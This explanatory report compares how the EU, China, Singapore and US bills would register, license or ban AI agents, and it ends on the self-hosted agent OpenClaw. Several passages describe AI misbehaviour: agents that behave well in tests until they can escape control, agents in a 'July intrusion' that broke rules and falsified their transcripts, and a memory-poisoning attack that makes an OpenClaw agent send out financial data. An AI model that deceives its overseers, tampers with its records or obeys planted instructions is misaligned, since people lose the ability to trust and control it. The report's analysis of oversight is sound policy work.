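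Some systems for listed uses are exempt from the high-risk rules because they do only a narrow or preparatory task. If the hiring agent only sorted applications into folders by job title, for example, its provider would still have to register it. The Commission proposed dropping this duty, but Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, kept it and shortened the form. The provider must still name the exemption it relies on, but no longer has to summarise its reasons in the database. National authorities can still ask for the full assessment. Journalists and applicants can't, so they will find it harder to spot a provider that has wrongly exempted itself.

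### When a user gives the agent a different job

The Act's approach works reasonably well for a product with one purpose, but many agents will do almost anything their users ask. For example, an office manager at a building company might have a general-purpose agent for email, calendars and documents, and one day ask it to read 200 applications for a supervisor's job and pick the best ten.

Who is responsible depends largely on how the provider has described the agent. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat high-risk uses as part of a system's intended purpose if the provider presents the system as useful for a broad range of tasks and doesn't consistently exclude those uses, especially if they are feasible and foreseeable. In that case, the office agent would have been high-risk from the day it went on sale, and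 its provider would have had to build the log, assess the agent and register it before the manager saw it.

Most providers will probably prefer to exclude hiring from their products' intended uses. A sentence in the terms of service wouldn't be enough if the product's advertisements showed a manager sorting CVs. But if the provider excluded hiring clearly in all its materials, responsibility could pass to the building company. Under Article 25, a business that changes a system's intended purpose and thereby makes it high-risk takes on a provider's duties.

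On a strict reading, the building company would have to write technical documentation, carry out an assessment and make an entry in the EU database before the agent opened the first application. It couldn't realistically do this, because it built neither the model nor the scaffolding. The original provider wouldn't have to help, since the amended Act excuses providers that have clearly specified that their system must not be turned into a high-risk one.

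A single instruction may not change a system's intended purpose. If the manager merely misused the agent, it's unclear whether anyone has the high-risk duties. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, but even final guidelines won't bind the courts, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

In either case, the authorities would struggle to find out. The agent wouldn't be in the database, and the Act wouldn't have required it to keep a log, because it wasn't classified as high-risk. An applicant could complain, but would first have to learn that an agent had read the application. The provider is in a much better position to help, because it could program the agent to recognise when it is ranking job applicants and then either refuse or turn on a full log. Under the draft guidelines, the provider need only describe the limits clearly. A technical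 check would close the gap better than expecting a building company to certify an AI system.

The draft does close a different loophole, which is splitting a high-risk task among several sub-agents. In hiring, a provider might have one sub-agent extract qualifications, another score them and a third write the rejections, then argue that none of them makes a hiring decision. According to Slaughter and May's *A look at the Annex 1 and 3 EU AI Act guidelines*, the Commission would look at the linked actions together and ask whether they serve an intended high-risk purpose.

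### The Commission's position on agents

The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* confirms that agents aren't a separate legal category. The Commission considers that the existing definitions of AI systems and general-purpose models cover them. A model's autonomy and use of tools can also help determine whether it is classed as having "systemic risk", the category with the heaviest duties for models. The Commission describes its thinking on agents as preliminary and has invited bids for work on testing their safety and security.

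The 2026 amendment mentions "Agentic AI", but only in a list of codes for the organisations that carry out external assessments. Agents share a code with other emerging technologies that fit nowhere else on the list. The code helps show which assessors are competent to examine an agent, but doesn't give the agent's provider any new duties.

Another change makes the Commission's AI Office responsible for enforcing the Act for most systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, while national authorities generally supervise the others. The AI Office would therefore supervise OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, and a national regulator would supervise the travel firm, which rents its model. This gives the companies with the most widely used agents a single supervisor, but two agents that do the same job could have different supervisors.

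*Governing AI Agents Under the EU AI Act* (Staes-Polet, 2025) presents an analysis by The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance. The analysis treats an agent as a general-purpose model with scaffolding added. On this view, the Act's chapters on models and on high-risk systems both apply to agents. The researchers matched particular safeguards to the Act's articles and found that companies all along the supply chain have responsibilities.

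That is a fair reading of the hiring agent, but it fits the travel agent less well. The chapter on high-risk systems doesn't apply to the travel agent, and the duties on the model stay with the company that developed it. The firm that sets the agent's spending limit has neither set of duties. Gardhouse and Oueslati, in *The EU AI Act Is Not Ready for Agents*, identify another gap, in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. Agents can cause harm together when no single output is harmful, for example if fifty firms' agents overwhelm an airline's website in the same minute. This risk is recognised in the code, which has no guidance on preventing it or on whether model providers are responsible.

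### China's two filing systems

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), opened its register of algorithms in 2022 and began a second system for generative AI in 2023. A generative AI product needs an entry in both, which lawyers at the Chinese firm Fangda Partners call "dual filing" in the legal guide *Cybersecurity 2026* (Yin, Deng and colleagues, 2026). A product with no generative features, such as a video app's recommendation system, needs an entry only in the first.

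| | Algorithm filing | Generative AI filing |
|---|---|---|
| Where the company files | Central CAC | Provincial CAC |
| What the regulator sees | The type of algorithm, its use and a self-assessment | A security assessment covering training data, blocked words and test results |
| What the public sees | The company, the algorithm's purpose and a short account of how it works | The company, the service's name and its filing details |
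| Timing | Within ten working days of launch | Before public launch, in practice |

The duties apply to services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. Chinese regulators interpret this broadly enough to cover most public chatbots, but not tools that a company uses only internally. The purpose is partly political, since a company has to show that its model will refuse to produce content that the government forbids, as well as content that is dangerous in the ordinary sense.

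The algorithm filing is close to simple registration, because a company can launch first and file afterwards. The generative AI filing, like the US pesticide register, is in effect a licence. National technical guidance calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and for models to refuse at least 95% of the questions they aren't supposed to answer. Baidu, the Chinese search company, presented Ernie Bot in March 2023 but didn't open it to the general public until 31 August, after official approval.

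Other businesses help enforce the rules. In the summer of 2023, Apple removed many chatbot apps from its Chinese store because they lacked the required approval. An app store can do this fairly easily because it already reviews each app before listing it.

The CAC reported that 302 generative AI services had completed the filing by the end of 2024, 238 of them that year. Another 105 apps had used a lighter procedure for products that call a model someone else has already filed. The algorithm register has thousands of entries. The lighter procedure would make sense for agents. The travel firm could rely on its model supplier's tests and file only a short entry, although the regulator would then learn little about what the agent is allowed to buy.

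### China's 2026 policy on agents

On 8 May 2026 the CAC and two other Chinese government bodies issued the "Implementation Opinions", a document specifically on agents. It defines agents as systems that can perceive, remember, decide, interact and carry out tasks on their own, according to Science and Technology Daily's *China to Promote Innovative Development of AI Agents* (2026). Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* calls the document significant because it treats agents as a separate subject of regulation rather than as one more use of language models.

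The Opinions set out policies for government bodies to pursue and don't bind companies, so a regulator couldn't fine the travel firm solely for breaching them. English-language reports differ on their status. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) calls them guidelines, while City News Service's *China Unveils First Comprehensive AI Agent Regulations* describes them as rules that mandate human oversight.

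They do show where binding rules may be heading. City News Service reports that agents in high-risk sectors such as healthcare and public safety would face compulsory standards, government filing and product recalls, while low-risk sectors would regulate themselves. This resembles the EU's approach in that an agent's duties would depend on its sector. Users would keep the final say over decisions and be able to see what their agents do. The same document sets a target of 70% of major industries adopting agents by 2027, so officials have to promote the technology while they write its rules. Meanwhile, a public-facing agent that generates text would probably still need the existing filings.

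Singapore has taken a different approach in IMDA's voluntary framework, which applies to agents whatever their purpose. It advises companies to give each agent its own identity, linked to a person or department accountable for it. It also advises them to decide who is responsible at each stage, require human approval for risky or hard-to-reverse actions, and log what the agent does. A company that followed this advice would give the travel agent an identity, an approval step for large payments and a log, none of which the EU's Act requires for it. There is no public register in which a guesthouse owner could look the agent up.

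### Can a register handle millions of agents?

China's experience shows that a government can register thousands of products and review hundreds of them a year. At the 2024 rate of 238 services, the regulator could review the 30 products in the AI Agent Index in about six weeks. Reviewing the 50,000 hobbyists imagined under Warner's bill would take 210 years. Even if a regulator hired more reviewers and used AI to help, it would still need to reserve detailed reviews for a small share of agents.

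The EU has no evidence yet from a working register, but it has had to delay its high-risk rules by 16 months, before receiving any compulsory entries, because the standards and national authorities weren't ready. Deciding what makes a hiring agent safe and finding enough qualified people to check are much harder than building a database of names and addresses.

Both governments also made registration easier by counting products instead of instances. If every instance needed its own entry, a firm that started 1,000 copies a day would create more entries in one day than China's generative AI filing system had accepted by the end of 2024. Software could handle entries at that rate, but only if nobody had to read them.

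## Licences for highly autonomous agents

Under a licensing rule, an authority would have to read the entries and decide whether what the agent may do is acceptable before the travel firm could switch it on. A licence can therefore stop a deployment before it harms anyone. A register helps the guesthouse owner find the firm after harm has occurred, and a bond such as the one in Werbach's top tier helps to pay the owner.

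Three proposals would have an authority assess different things. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, propose certificates that cap how independently an agent works. Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, propose stopping developers from building agents that are too good at long-term planning. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a pending U.S. Senate bill, would require developers of the largest models to take part in federal tests.

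| | Autonomy certificate | Ban on long-term planners | Risk Evaluation Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | How far the agent works without its user | Sufficient ability to plan over long periods | More than 10²⁶ operations to train the model |
| Who decides | An independent body | Lawmakers, once for all such agents | The Energy Secretary runs the tests, but the developer decides on release |
| Evidence | A working agent and a written case | No test result would be enough | Code, training data and the model itself, on request |
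| On refusal | The developer revises the agent or the case and tries again | Nobody may build the agent | No power to refuse a model that tests badly; fines for not taking part |

None of these proposals is strictly a licence. Feng and colleagues don't propose making their certificate compulsory, Cohen and colleagues would ban the agents they worry about, and the Senate bill doesn't set a standard for passing.

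### One travel agent at five levels

Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design choice that is separate from capability. A very capable agent that must consult its user before every action has much less autonomy than a simple one that runs calculations unsupervised in the background all day. They name each of their five levels of autonomy after the user's role.

| Level | Customer's role | The Lisbon trip |
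|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The customer plans the trip, and the agent suggests searches or summarises reviews on request |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both can edit the plan; the customer picks a hotel while the agent looks for trains, and can take over any task |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads, but asks whether the customer would rather stay by the river or in the old town |
| 4 | Approver | The agent makes the choices and asks only when it is stuck or needs a sign-off |
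| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything; the customer can read the log and press an emergency off-switch |

The invented agent card for this trip requires the customer to approve any single payment above €500, which makes the agent level 4. If the firm changed that setting to "never ask", and the agent had no other reason to contact the customer, it would be level 5. If the firm changed it to "ask what I want before choosing each hotel", the agent would drop to level 3. The model, the tools and the €900 budget would be the same in all three versions.

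The payment threshold also matters. On the night of the double booking, no payment reached €500, so the agent never asked for approval and in effect worked at level 5. With a threshold of €300, it would have asked about both hotels, and the customer would probably have noticed the second. But the customer was asleep, so nothing would have been booked until morning.

Approval also protects people only if they pay attention. Feng and colleagues worry about users who approve requests without reading them, and about agents with aims of their own that could gradually talk an inattentive user into something risky. They point out that a level 4 agent that can earn money after one tap from its user is about as risky as a level 5 agent that earns it without approval. A law that licensed only level 5 agents would therefore encourage firms to avoid licensing by adding an approval step that users don't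 read.

Legislators would also have to write their own definition of each level, because existing scales for AI agents differ. Carmakers and regulators share a scale for self-driving cars, which *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) cites as an example of how regulation can be based on levels. ARC adopts the five levels above and calls for stricter controls at the higher ones. But an agent that needs approval before every payment is level 4 for Feng and colleagues and only A2, on a scale from A0 to A4, in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026). The meaning of level 3 also varies among the scales collected in *Defining AI Agents* (2026), with the AI as a collaborator in one and the user as a consultant in another.

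### What the firm would have to prove

An autonomy certificate would set the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may work, given its model, prompts, tools and environment. A government agency, a non-profit or a company could issue it. Feng and colleagues mention the UK AI Security Institute and METR as examples.

The travel firm would give the issuer a working copy of its agent and an "autonomy case". This is modelled on a safety case, an evidence-based argument that a system is safe in a particular setting, but it only has to show that the agent stays at or below a certain level of autonomy. The firm might argue that its agent never pays more than €500 without approval, and attach records of 2,000 test bookings. The issuer would then run its own private tests. If the agent failed, the issuer would tell the firm and ask for a revised agent or a better case.

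This proposal is for certification, like the voluntary kind in Warner's bill. It would become a licensing scheme if a law stopped firms from running agents above their certified level.

Feng and colleagues also sketch a way to measure an agent's level of autonomy. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone, and if it reaches a chosen success rate, it counts as level 5. If it doesn't, a person or another AI system helps, at first only by giving approvals, then by giving advice and so on, until the agent succeeds. The agent's level depends on how much help it needed. Testers can save money by starting at the level they expect.

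This test mixes up autonomy and skill, which the rest of the paper keeps separate. Suppose an AI travel agent never asks its customer anything and books the wrong hotel half the time. It would fail the first round, so it wouldn't count as level 5, although its customer has no more control than the customer of a level 5 agent that works well. A regulator should worry more about the bad agent. A better test would measure how often an agent does something consequential without asking, whether or not it turns out well.

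### Does a certificate survive an update?

Feng and colleagues accept that a change to the model, tools, prompts or surroundings can invalidate a certificate, because it may affect when the agent consults its user. The developer would then have to repeat the procedure, though this might be quicker for a minor update.

Requiring a renewal each time an agent changes could create a lot of paperwork. If 1,000 certified agents each changed once a month and each renewal took two working days, the issuers would need about 110 full-time staff for renewals alone. The travel firm might also not hear about a model update that required a renewal.

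It's also hard to say which changes are minor. The firm might change the instruction "ask before paying" to "ask before paying if the customer is likely to object". That adds only a few words, but the agent now decides when to ask. By contrast, replacing the whole model might not change how the agent handles payments.

Whether a certificate should stay valid when the model changes depends on where the firm puts the spending limit. If the €500 rule is a sentence in the agent's prompt, a new model may interpret it differently, so the old tests prove little. If the payment service refuses larger payments until the customer confirms them, neither a new model nor a new prompt can change that. The limit would have to cover the running total, or the agent could split an €800 payment in two. A certificate for this kind of limit could reasonably stay valid when the model changes, but not when the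 firm adds a tool that lets the agent pay some other way. An authority could therefore let firms change models freely while the limits enforced outside the agent stayed in place, and ask for a new application when they added a tool that can spend money or delete data.

Another option is to lower an agent's autonomy temporarily without switching it off. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* separates whether an agent may take part in an action from how independently it may act. After a model update, the travel agent could keep its permission to make payments but need approval for each payment until the firm had repeated the tests.

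### Agents that nobody may build

Cohen and four colleagues think that some agents can't be tested safely. The colleagues include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and Hadfield, who proposed the public register of agents. Their article in *Science* is about "long-term planning agents", which choose actions to achieve a goal over a long period.

Some argue that a highly autonomous agent has an incentive to deceive people and escape their control, because almost any long-term goal is easier to reach if nobody can interrupt. An agent capable enough to see this can also see that misbehaving in a test would get it shut down, so it would do best to behave well until it had a real opportunity. An authority couldn't use a good test result to decide on a licence, because the result would look the same whether the agent was safe or only waiting.

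Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't be allowed to build sufficiently capable agents of this kind, and that governments should strictly control the resources needed to make them. They also propose mandatory reporting. The rules would therefore apply to a company while it was still gathering those resources, long before it had an agent to examine.

The July intrusion gives this argument some support, since many of the agents knowingly broke the rules and some falsified their transcripts. But METR discovered this afterwards, so records can evidently still reveal some bad behaviour by today's agents. The article's claim is about agents capable enough to hide it, and nobody knows exactly how capable an agent would have to be to do that.

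A ban also needs a test that an inspector can apply before the agent exists. The travel agent, which plans for one night, is hardly a long-term planner, while Suleyman's imagined agent, which trades for months, clearly is. But the same model could run both with different scaffolding. If the ban applied to the model, the travel firm would lose the model it relies on, but if it applied only to the finished agent, anyone with access to the model could build the forbidden kind in an afternoon.

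### A test without a pass mark

The Risk Evaluation Act avoids this problem by measuring the computing power used in training. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced it on 29 September 2025. Legisletter's *S. 2938* shows no action since the bill was referred to the Senate Commerce Committee that day. Like the two agent bills, it will lapse in January unless Congress passes it.

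The bill applies to AI systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The Energy Secretary could propose another definition, but Congress would have to approve it by resolution. The Department of Energy would have 90 days to set up a testing programme, with classified tests and "red teams" that try to get round a system's safeguards as a skilled attacker would. Developers would have to take part and, if the Secretary asked, hand over their code, training data and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). A developer that didn't comply couldn't release its system, even as open source, and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

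The bill would require developers to take part in testing but not to pass. If the tests showed that a model would help anyone break into a power grid, the department would give the developer a formal report on the risks, and the developer could still release the model. The text doesn't support the claim in Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) that a model couldn't go on sale until it met the bill's safety criteria. The Office of Sen. Josh Hawley's *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025) describes the purpose as transparency, which is closer to the text.

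The department might still gain some power to delay a release, because the bill doesn't define when a developer has finished taking part. If officials required every test to be complete first, a long queue would hold up a model as effectively as a refusal. *Review* (2025), a post on a blog about chemical-plant security, calls the bill a de facto regulatory scheme that would certainly grow into active regulation. It also notes that the bill provides no new money.

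The tests would measure how likely a system is to cause an "adverse AI incident", a term defined very broadly. It includes any "loss-of-control scenario", which can be as minor as a system behaving contrary to its instructions. An AI travel agent that books two hotels when its customer wanted one arguably qualifies. The department's figures would mean very little unless it separated such mistakes from cases in which an agent resists being shut down.

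The bill could lead to licensing later. Within 360 days of enactment, the Secretary would have to recommend to Congress a permanent system of oversight, including certification procedures and licensing requirements. The programme would also develop options for preventing superintelligence, including nationalisation, and would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that warns of extinction from AI, welcomes the bill as a foundation for governing AI and finds only small problems in it. The programme is a sensible way to learn whether licensing could work, provided it is funded.

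It would do little to control autonomy, however. The travel firm rents its model, so it could move its agent from level 4 to level 5 without telling the department. *Position* (2025) argues that governments should regulate agents by how autonomously they operate, because training compute is a poor measure of abilities that come from computing done while the agent works. A smaller model that thinks for hours could fall below the threshold and still be more dangerous than a larger model above it.

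### When permission is worth the wait

The best argument for licensing is that some harms can't be undone. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, in another article in *Science*, include an irreversible loss of human control among the risks of increasingly autonomous AI. An agent could also do irreversible harm on a far smaller scale, such as deleting a hospital's only copy of its records. A bond would not restore them, and a log would only show who had lost them. Licensing would also require the developer, who knows most about the agent, to provide evidence of its safety before anyone relied on it.

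But it's hard to produce good enough evidence. If an agent completes 1,000 test bookings without a serious error, we can be 95% confident that its true error rate is below about 0.3%. That would still allow up to 3,000 serious errors in a million real bookings. Showing with the same confidence that the rate was below one in a million would take about three million error-free tests. The tests would also have to resemble real use, and the agent would have to behave the same way in both, which Cohen and colleagues doubt.

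Tests are least useful where the case for a licence is strongest, which is when an agent can take irreversible actions. An error rate of 0.3% may be fine for hotel bookings, because the firm can refund the customer, but not for deleting medical records. For irreversible actions, an authority would do better to ask for limits outside the agent's control, such as backups the agent can't reach, than for a long list of successful tests.

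Licensing also takes time. When Hawley and Blumenthal introduced their bill, Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* (2025) reported White House warnings that regulation could hamper innovation and competition with China. Delay can also make people less safe. If the travel firm found that a dishonest hotel could trick its agent into paying deposits, it would want to fix the fault that day rather than wait for a 30-day review, so any licence would need an exception for urgent repairs.

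The worry about entrenching large firms applies to some designs more than others. The cost of preparing an autonomy case would burden small firms most, as would the cost of outside checks under the Stop Rogue AI Act. The Senate bill's threshold would burden small firms much less, since training a model that large probably costs at least tens of millions of dollars. But the threshold does this by exempting most of the people who decide what agents may do.

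Regulators would also need to understand what they were approving. The Department of Energy oversees the US nuclear-weapons laboratories, so it has experience of classified testing, but it would have only 90 days and no new money to get started. The independent issuers that Feng and colleagues suggest could hire specialists more easily, but they might depend on fees from the firms they assess, as certifiers could under Warner's bill.

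These objections suggest keeping licensing narrow rather than rejecting it. It makes most sense for agents that act without approval and can take serious, irreversible actions. Autonomy alone is a poor trigger, since a calculator agent that runs unsupervised all day is harmless. The travel agent can waste €900, but that hardly justifies making a two-person firm wait for a licence.

### A licence or a ban?

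The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced on 23 September 2026, goes much further by combining a licence with a prohibition. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) explains that the Act would ban any system that exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Such a system could not be approved even with evidence that it was safe.

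The licence is for other advanced systems, those trained with 10²⁵ or more operations (a tenth of the Hawley–Blumenthal threshold). Work on them would stop immediately until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. A company would then need a charter from the department to build or sell them. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), the company would have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public deployment.

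The dispute is over the bill's six "superintelligence precursor characteristics", traits that could lead to superintelligence. *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI for what tomorrow’s AI* (2026), in the libertarian magazine Reason, points out that nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of them. One is the capacity to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it. Another is the ability to get round restrictions to hack into computers. The sponsors said in their press release that today's models can do both, so by their account the bill would outlaw AI already in use. Reason also objects that people could face criminal penalties, up to 20 years in prison, for reckless violations as well as intentional ones.

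Reason is right about the wording. A literal reading could even cover the travel firm, which only uses its general-purpose model to book hotel rooms, because the model can probably do some AI research too. Casar told reporters that the bill wouldn't pause all AI systems, but that offers little reassurance to a firm whose supplier sells a model with a listed trait.

The sponsors might answer that they mean to reach current models. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, cites the July intrusion. It adds that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had each promised to stop or pause if their technology outpaced their safeguards, and accuses them of racing ahead instead. Casar says food trucks are more tightly regulated than the AI industry. These are good reasons to give an outside authority the power to say no, but weaker reasons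 for a rule that no authority can relax, whatever the evidence.

Some people who want tighter control of AI also object to the Sanders-Casar bill. Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, supports an AI agency and would consider a temporary pause, even one lasting years, but opposes a permanent ban by one country. The head of the Alliance for Secure AI, which backs the Stop Rogue AI Act, praised Sanders and Casar but called for a more measured approach. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) reports that several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the Sanders-Casar bill.

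The sponsors, Sanders and Casar, had already narrowed one definition. Their summary of 3 September, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, while the introduced bill covers only those that exceed it in most of them. The bill has little chance of passing in this Congress, and in November Casar called for a "skinny bill" in the next one, aimed only at AI that builds better AI.

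The charter is the closest to a licence in the federal bills discussed so far, but it depends on a model's size, not on what an agent may do with the model. Delaware's optional scheme is closer to licensing agent deployment. None of these bills would require the travel firm to get permission before deleting its €500 approval rule.

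## Open-source agents that people run themselves

If the travel firm deletes its approval rule, an official still knows which company to contact. But if the customer who wanted four days in Lisbon runs an agent on a laptop at home instead of using the firm, no company is running the agent, so there is no company to register it, log its actions or apply for a licence. OpenClaw, a free personal agent that spread quickly in early 2026, lets anyone run an agent this way.

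### From weekend project to foundation

Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, released OpenClaw in November 2025. IMDA's *Case Study* (2026) says it began as a hobbyist's "vibe-coding" project, meaning that an AI wrote much of the code. People send it instructions through apps such as WhatsApp, Telegram and Slack. It can read their files, remember their preferences and use "skills", which are add-on files with instructions for particular tasks.

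In February 2026 Steinberger joined OpenAI. Fortune (2026) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised that OpenClaw would move to a foundation with the company's support. The OpenClaw Foundation is now a US non-profit with ten named staff and OpenAI among its major donors, though Steinberger still makes the technical decisions. The foundation publishes the code under the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy, change or sell it.

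Installing OpenClaw takes a few minutes. In NVIDIA's *Install a local-first AI agent*, the user pastes one line into a terminal, accepts a security disclaimer and chooses either a commercial model, such as Claude or GPT, or an open-weight one that runs on the user's own machine. Users who run the model themselves don't need an account with anyone. OpenClaw still has a field for an API key, but according to its *Ollama setup*, any value will do.

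This makes it very hard to know how many people use OpenClaw. The foundation claims 4.5 million new "claws" a week, but that can't be a count of people, because it would come to 234 million in a year. Many are probably reinstallations or short-lived copies. The United Nations University (UNU) reports that 135,000 copies were found exposed to the internet in early 2026, but that leaves out everyone who set up OpenClaw more carefully. A regulator who wanted to register these agents would have no list to start from.

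### What went wrong

By default, OpenClaw had all the permissions of the account that installed it, so it could open any file its user could, including files that stored keys to other services. It might also obey anyone who posted in a shared Slack channel it was connected to. According to IMDA, a public database listed over 400 vulnerabilities related to OpenClaw by late April 2026. More than 100 were of high severity, and more than ten were critical.

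The agent's long-term memory allows attacks that are hard to notice. In IMDA's example, the agent remembers two hidden instructions that each look harmless. One is to gather all relevant data in one place whenever it prepares a financial report, and the other is to copy any such collection to an outside backup. The next time its owner asks for a financial report, the agent sends the data to a stranger. A log that began on the day of the report would show the theft but not where the instructions came from.

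Skills were another weakness. The 341 malicious skills mentioned earlier were found in a scan of the marketplace ClawHub on 1 February, and the same researchers had found 824 by 16 February. OpenClaw partnered with VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, and the partnership is listed among the posts in OpenClaw's *Peter Steinberger*. Even so, *Multiple malicious OpenClaw skills found online* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported more in June, including two that steal data from Macs.

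The software has improved since then. The security firm Trail of Bits confirmed 24 vulnerabilities in an audit, none critical, and OpenClaw fixed all those it could act on, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026). One lesson was that a long-running agent has to keep checking its permissions, or it may keep using access that its owner has withdrawn. Similarly, an agent whose registration had been revoked could carry on with a task if banks and shops checked the register only at the start.

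### Warnings and workplace bans

Governments mostly responded with advice. In February the Dutch data protection authority called OpenClaw a "Trojan horse" and urged people and companies to keep such agents off sensitive systems, according to MLex's *Autonomous AI agents expose users to cyber dangers, Dutch data watchdog warns* (2026).

China went further inside its own institutions. In March, state agencies and state-owned companies, including the largest banks, received notices warning them against installing OpenClaw on office computers. The Star's *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (2026) reports that some employees couldn't install it even on personal phones that used the company's network. People who used it at work had to report it, according to heise online's *AI bot hype in China*. This requirement is a basic version of the inventory in the Stop Rogue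 AI Act, except that it depends on employees disclosing their own use. Several Chinese local governments were promoting OpenClaw at the same time, according to Reuters.

Two Chinese cybersecurity bodies advised the general public to run OpenClaw on a separate device or in an isolated environment, without administrator rights or private data, according to Newsgd's *China releases OpenClaw security guidance for users, cloud providers, developers*. Singapore's Cyber Security Agency gave similar advice in its *Advisory on Cybersecurity Risks of OpenClaw* (2026), which has separate lists for individuals and organisations. Only the list for organisations includes logging everything the agent does.

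None of these measures made people enter their agents in a state register or get a licence.

### Who could register it?

If the customer's copy of OpenClaw uses a commercial model and a hotel-search skill that a stranger uploaded to ClawHub, four parties could in theory take on a deployer's duties.

| Party | Register | Keep logs | Hold a licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors of the code | Yes, for the software, but they don't know who runs it | No, unless each copy reported back to them | For new releases; old copies would keep working |
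| Person who runs the agent | Yes | Yes, on a computer that the same person controls | Yes, but there could be millions of applicants |
| Model provider | Yes | Only of text that passes through its model | For the model, but not for what the agent may do |
| Publisher of the skill | Yes, perhaps through ClawHub | Only of what the skill sends back | For skills that handle money, for example |

The person who runs the agent is the only one who knows what it's for and can change what it may do. Most duties therefore belong with that person, and the U.S. Senate draft of Warner's bill would treat the customer as a provider. But a person running their own agent has no compliance staff and may not know what it did overnight.

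In May 2026 OpenClaw still kept its logs by default in a temporary folder that the computer empties whenever it restarts. Version 2.0 stores session records in a database (Pogorelec, 2026, *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite*). That should make them last longer, but the owner can still edit or delete them, and the agent might be able to as well, since it has its owner's permissions. IMDA recommends keeping logs and off-switches in a separate system that the agent can't reach. This is sensible for a bank, but most people won't do it for tasks like booking a holiday.

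Some of these agents will have a deployer again. Microsoft has announced Scout, which is built on OpenClaw and has security controls for businesses. An employer that used Scout could get logs and identifiers from Microsoft. People who run the original code at home would still have to arrange their own.

### When no company sees the model's traffic

A self-hosted agent isn't necessarily private. If the user chooses a commercial model, OpenClaw sends the user's messages to the model provider and may include files or emails as background, often without the user realising. The provider could therefore do much of the monitoring that a deployer would do. For instance, it could notice that an agent was writing scam emails and close the account, but it wouldn't know that a payment was fraudulent if the text looked like an ordinary booking.

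When a customer runs an open-weight model on their own laptop, no outside company needs to see the instructions or the model's reasoning, and no model provider has an account to close. OpenClaw's *Local models* warns that such models also lack the safety filters that commercial providers apply. The airline and the bank still see the requests they each receive, but not the rest of the trip.

Running a model at home used to require expensive equipment. An earlier version of OpenClaw's *Local models* recommended at least two top-of-the-range Mac Studios or equivalent, at about $30,000, for comfortable use. The smallest setup OpenClaw now manages needs at least 8 gigabytes of memory, which an ordinary laptop has. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because the newer one is only a minimum, and OpenClaw cautions that a model able to answer a short question may still fail at an agent's work.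 NVIDIA suggests larger models for graphics cards with 12 gigabytes or more, which many gaming computers have.

Many people will use both commercial and local models. OpenClaw can be set to use a commercial model and switch to a local one when the commercial service returns an error. If the provider closed the customer's account, the agent might continue with the local model. Each provider would also hold only part of the record of the agent's activity. In their visibility paper, Chan and colleagues point out that someone could assemble an agent from several companies' systems, none of which seems important enough by itself to justify monitoring.

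A user can just as easily remove OpenClaw's own identifying information by changing one setting. The software can attach its name and version to requests it sends to a model provider, but it leaves these out when the user enters a custom address, probably because some servers reject unfamiliar requests.

### Checks by cloud companies and banks

Chan and colleagues suggest two groups of companies that could oversee agents without a deployer. One is compute providers, the cloud companies that rent out servers. A person who ran 10,000 agents on an open-weight model would probably have to rent many specialised chips. The cloud company could notice, ask whether the chips were for agents and require proof that the customer had set up identifiers or logs. Large deployments deserve the most attention anyway, because a mistake or a dishonest owner can affect more people.

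This wouldn't reach the customer's laptop. It could also miss 10,000 agents that call a commercial model, because most of the computing would happen on the model provider's servers. The model provider would have to spot them instead.

A cloud company can easily see how much computing a customer uses, but not what it's for. It might have to examine the customer's work to tell a fleet of agents from a chatbot or a scientific project. Since a handful of companies dominate the cloud market, Chan and colleagues warn that watching all their customers would amount to watching much of society. A cloud company with poor security could also leak the data it collected. Chan and colleagues suggest making the companies disclose what they collect and what governments ask them for, and perhaps giving users' representatives control of the records.

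The other group is tool and service providers, such as banks, airlines and booking sites. A bank could refuse payments from agents that don't carry an identifier from a trusted deployer. This check would apply even to an agent running on someone's laptop, because the agent has to deal with a seller to buy anything.

The agent could get round the check by using the bank's website as a person would. Chan and colleagues hope that many users will still prefer the official channel for agents because it's quicker and more reliable. For users who don't, they suggest better tests for telling humans from software, though these would have to keep up with the agents' abilities. They also suggest that services require proof of human identity before high-risk actions, but they concede that agents could forge or steal identity documents.

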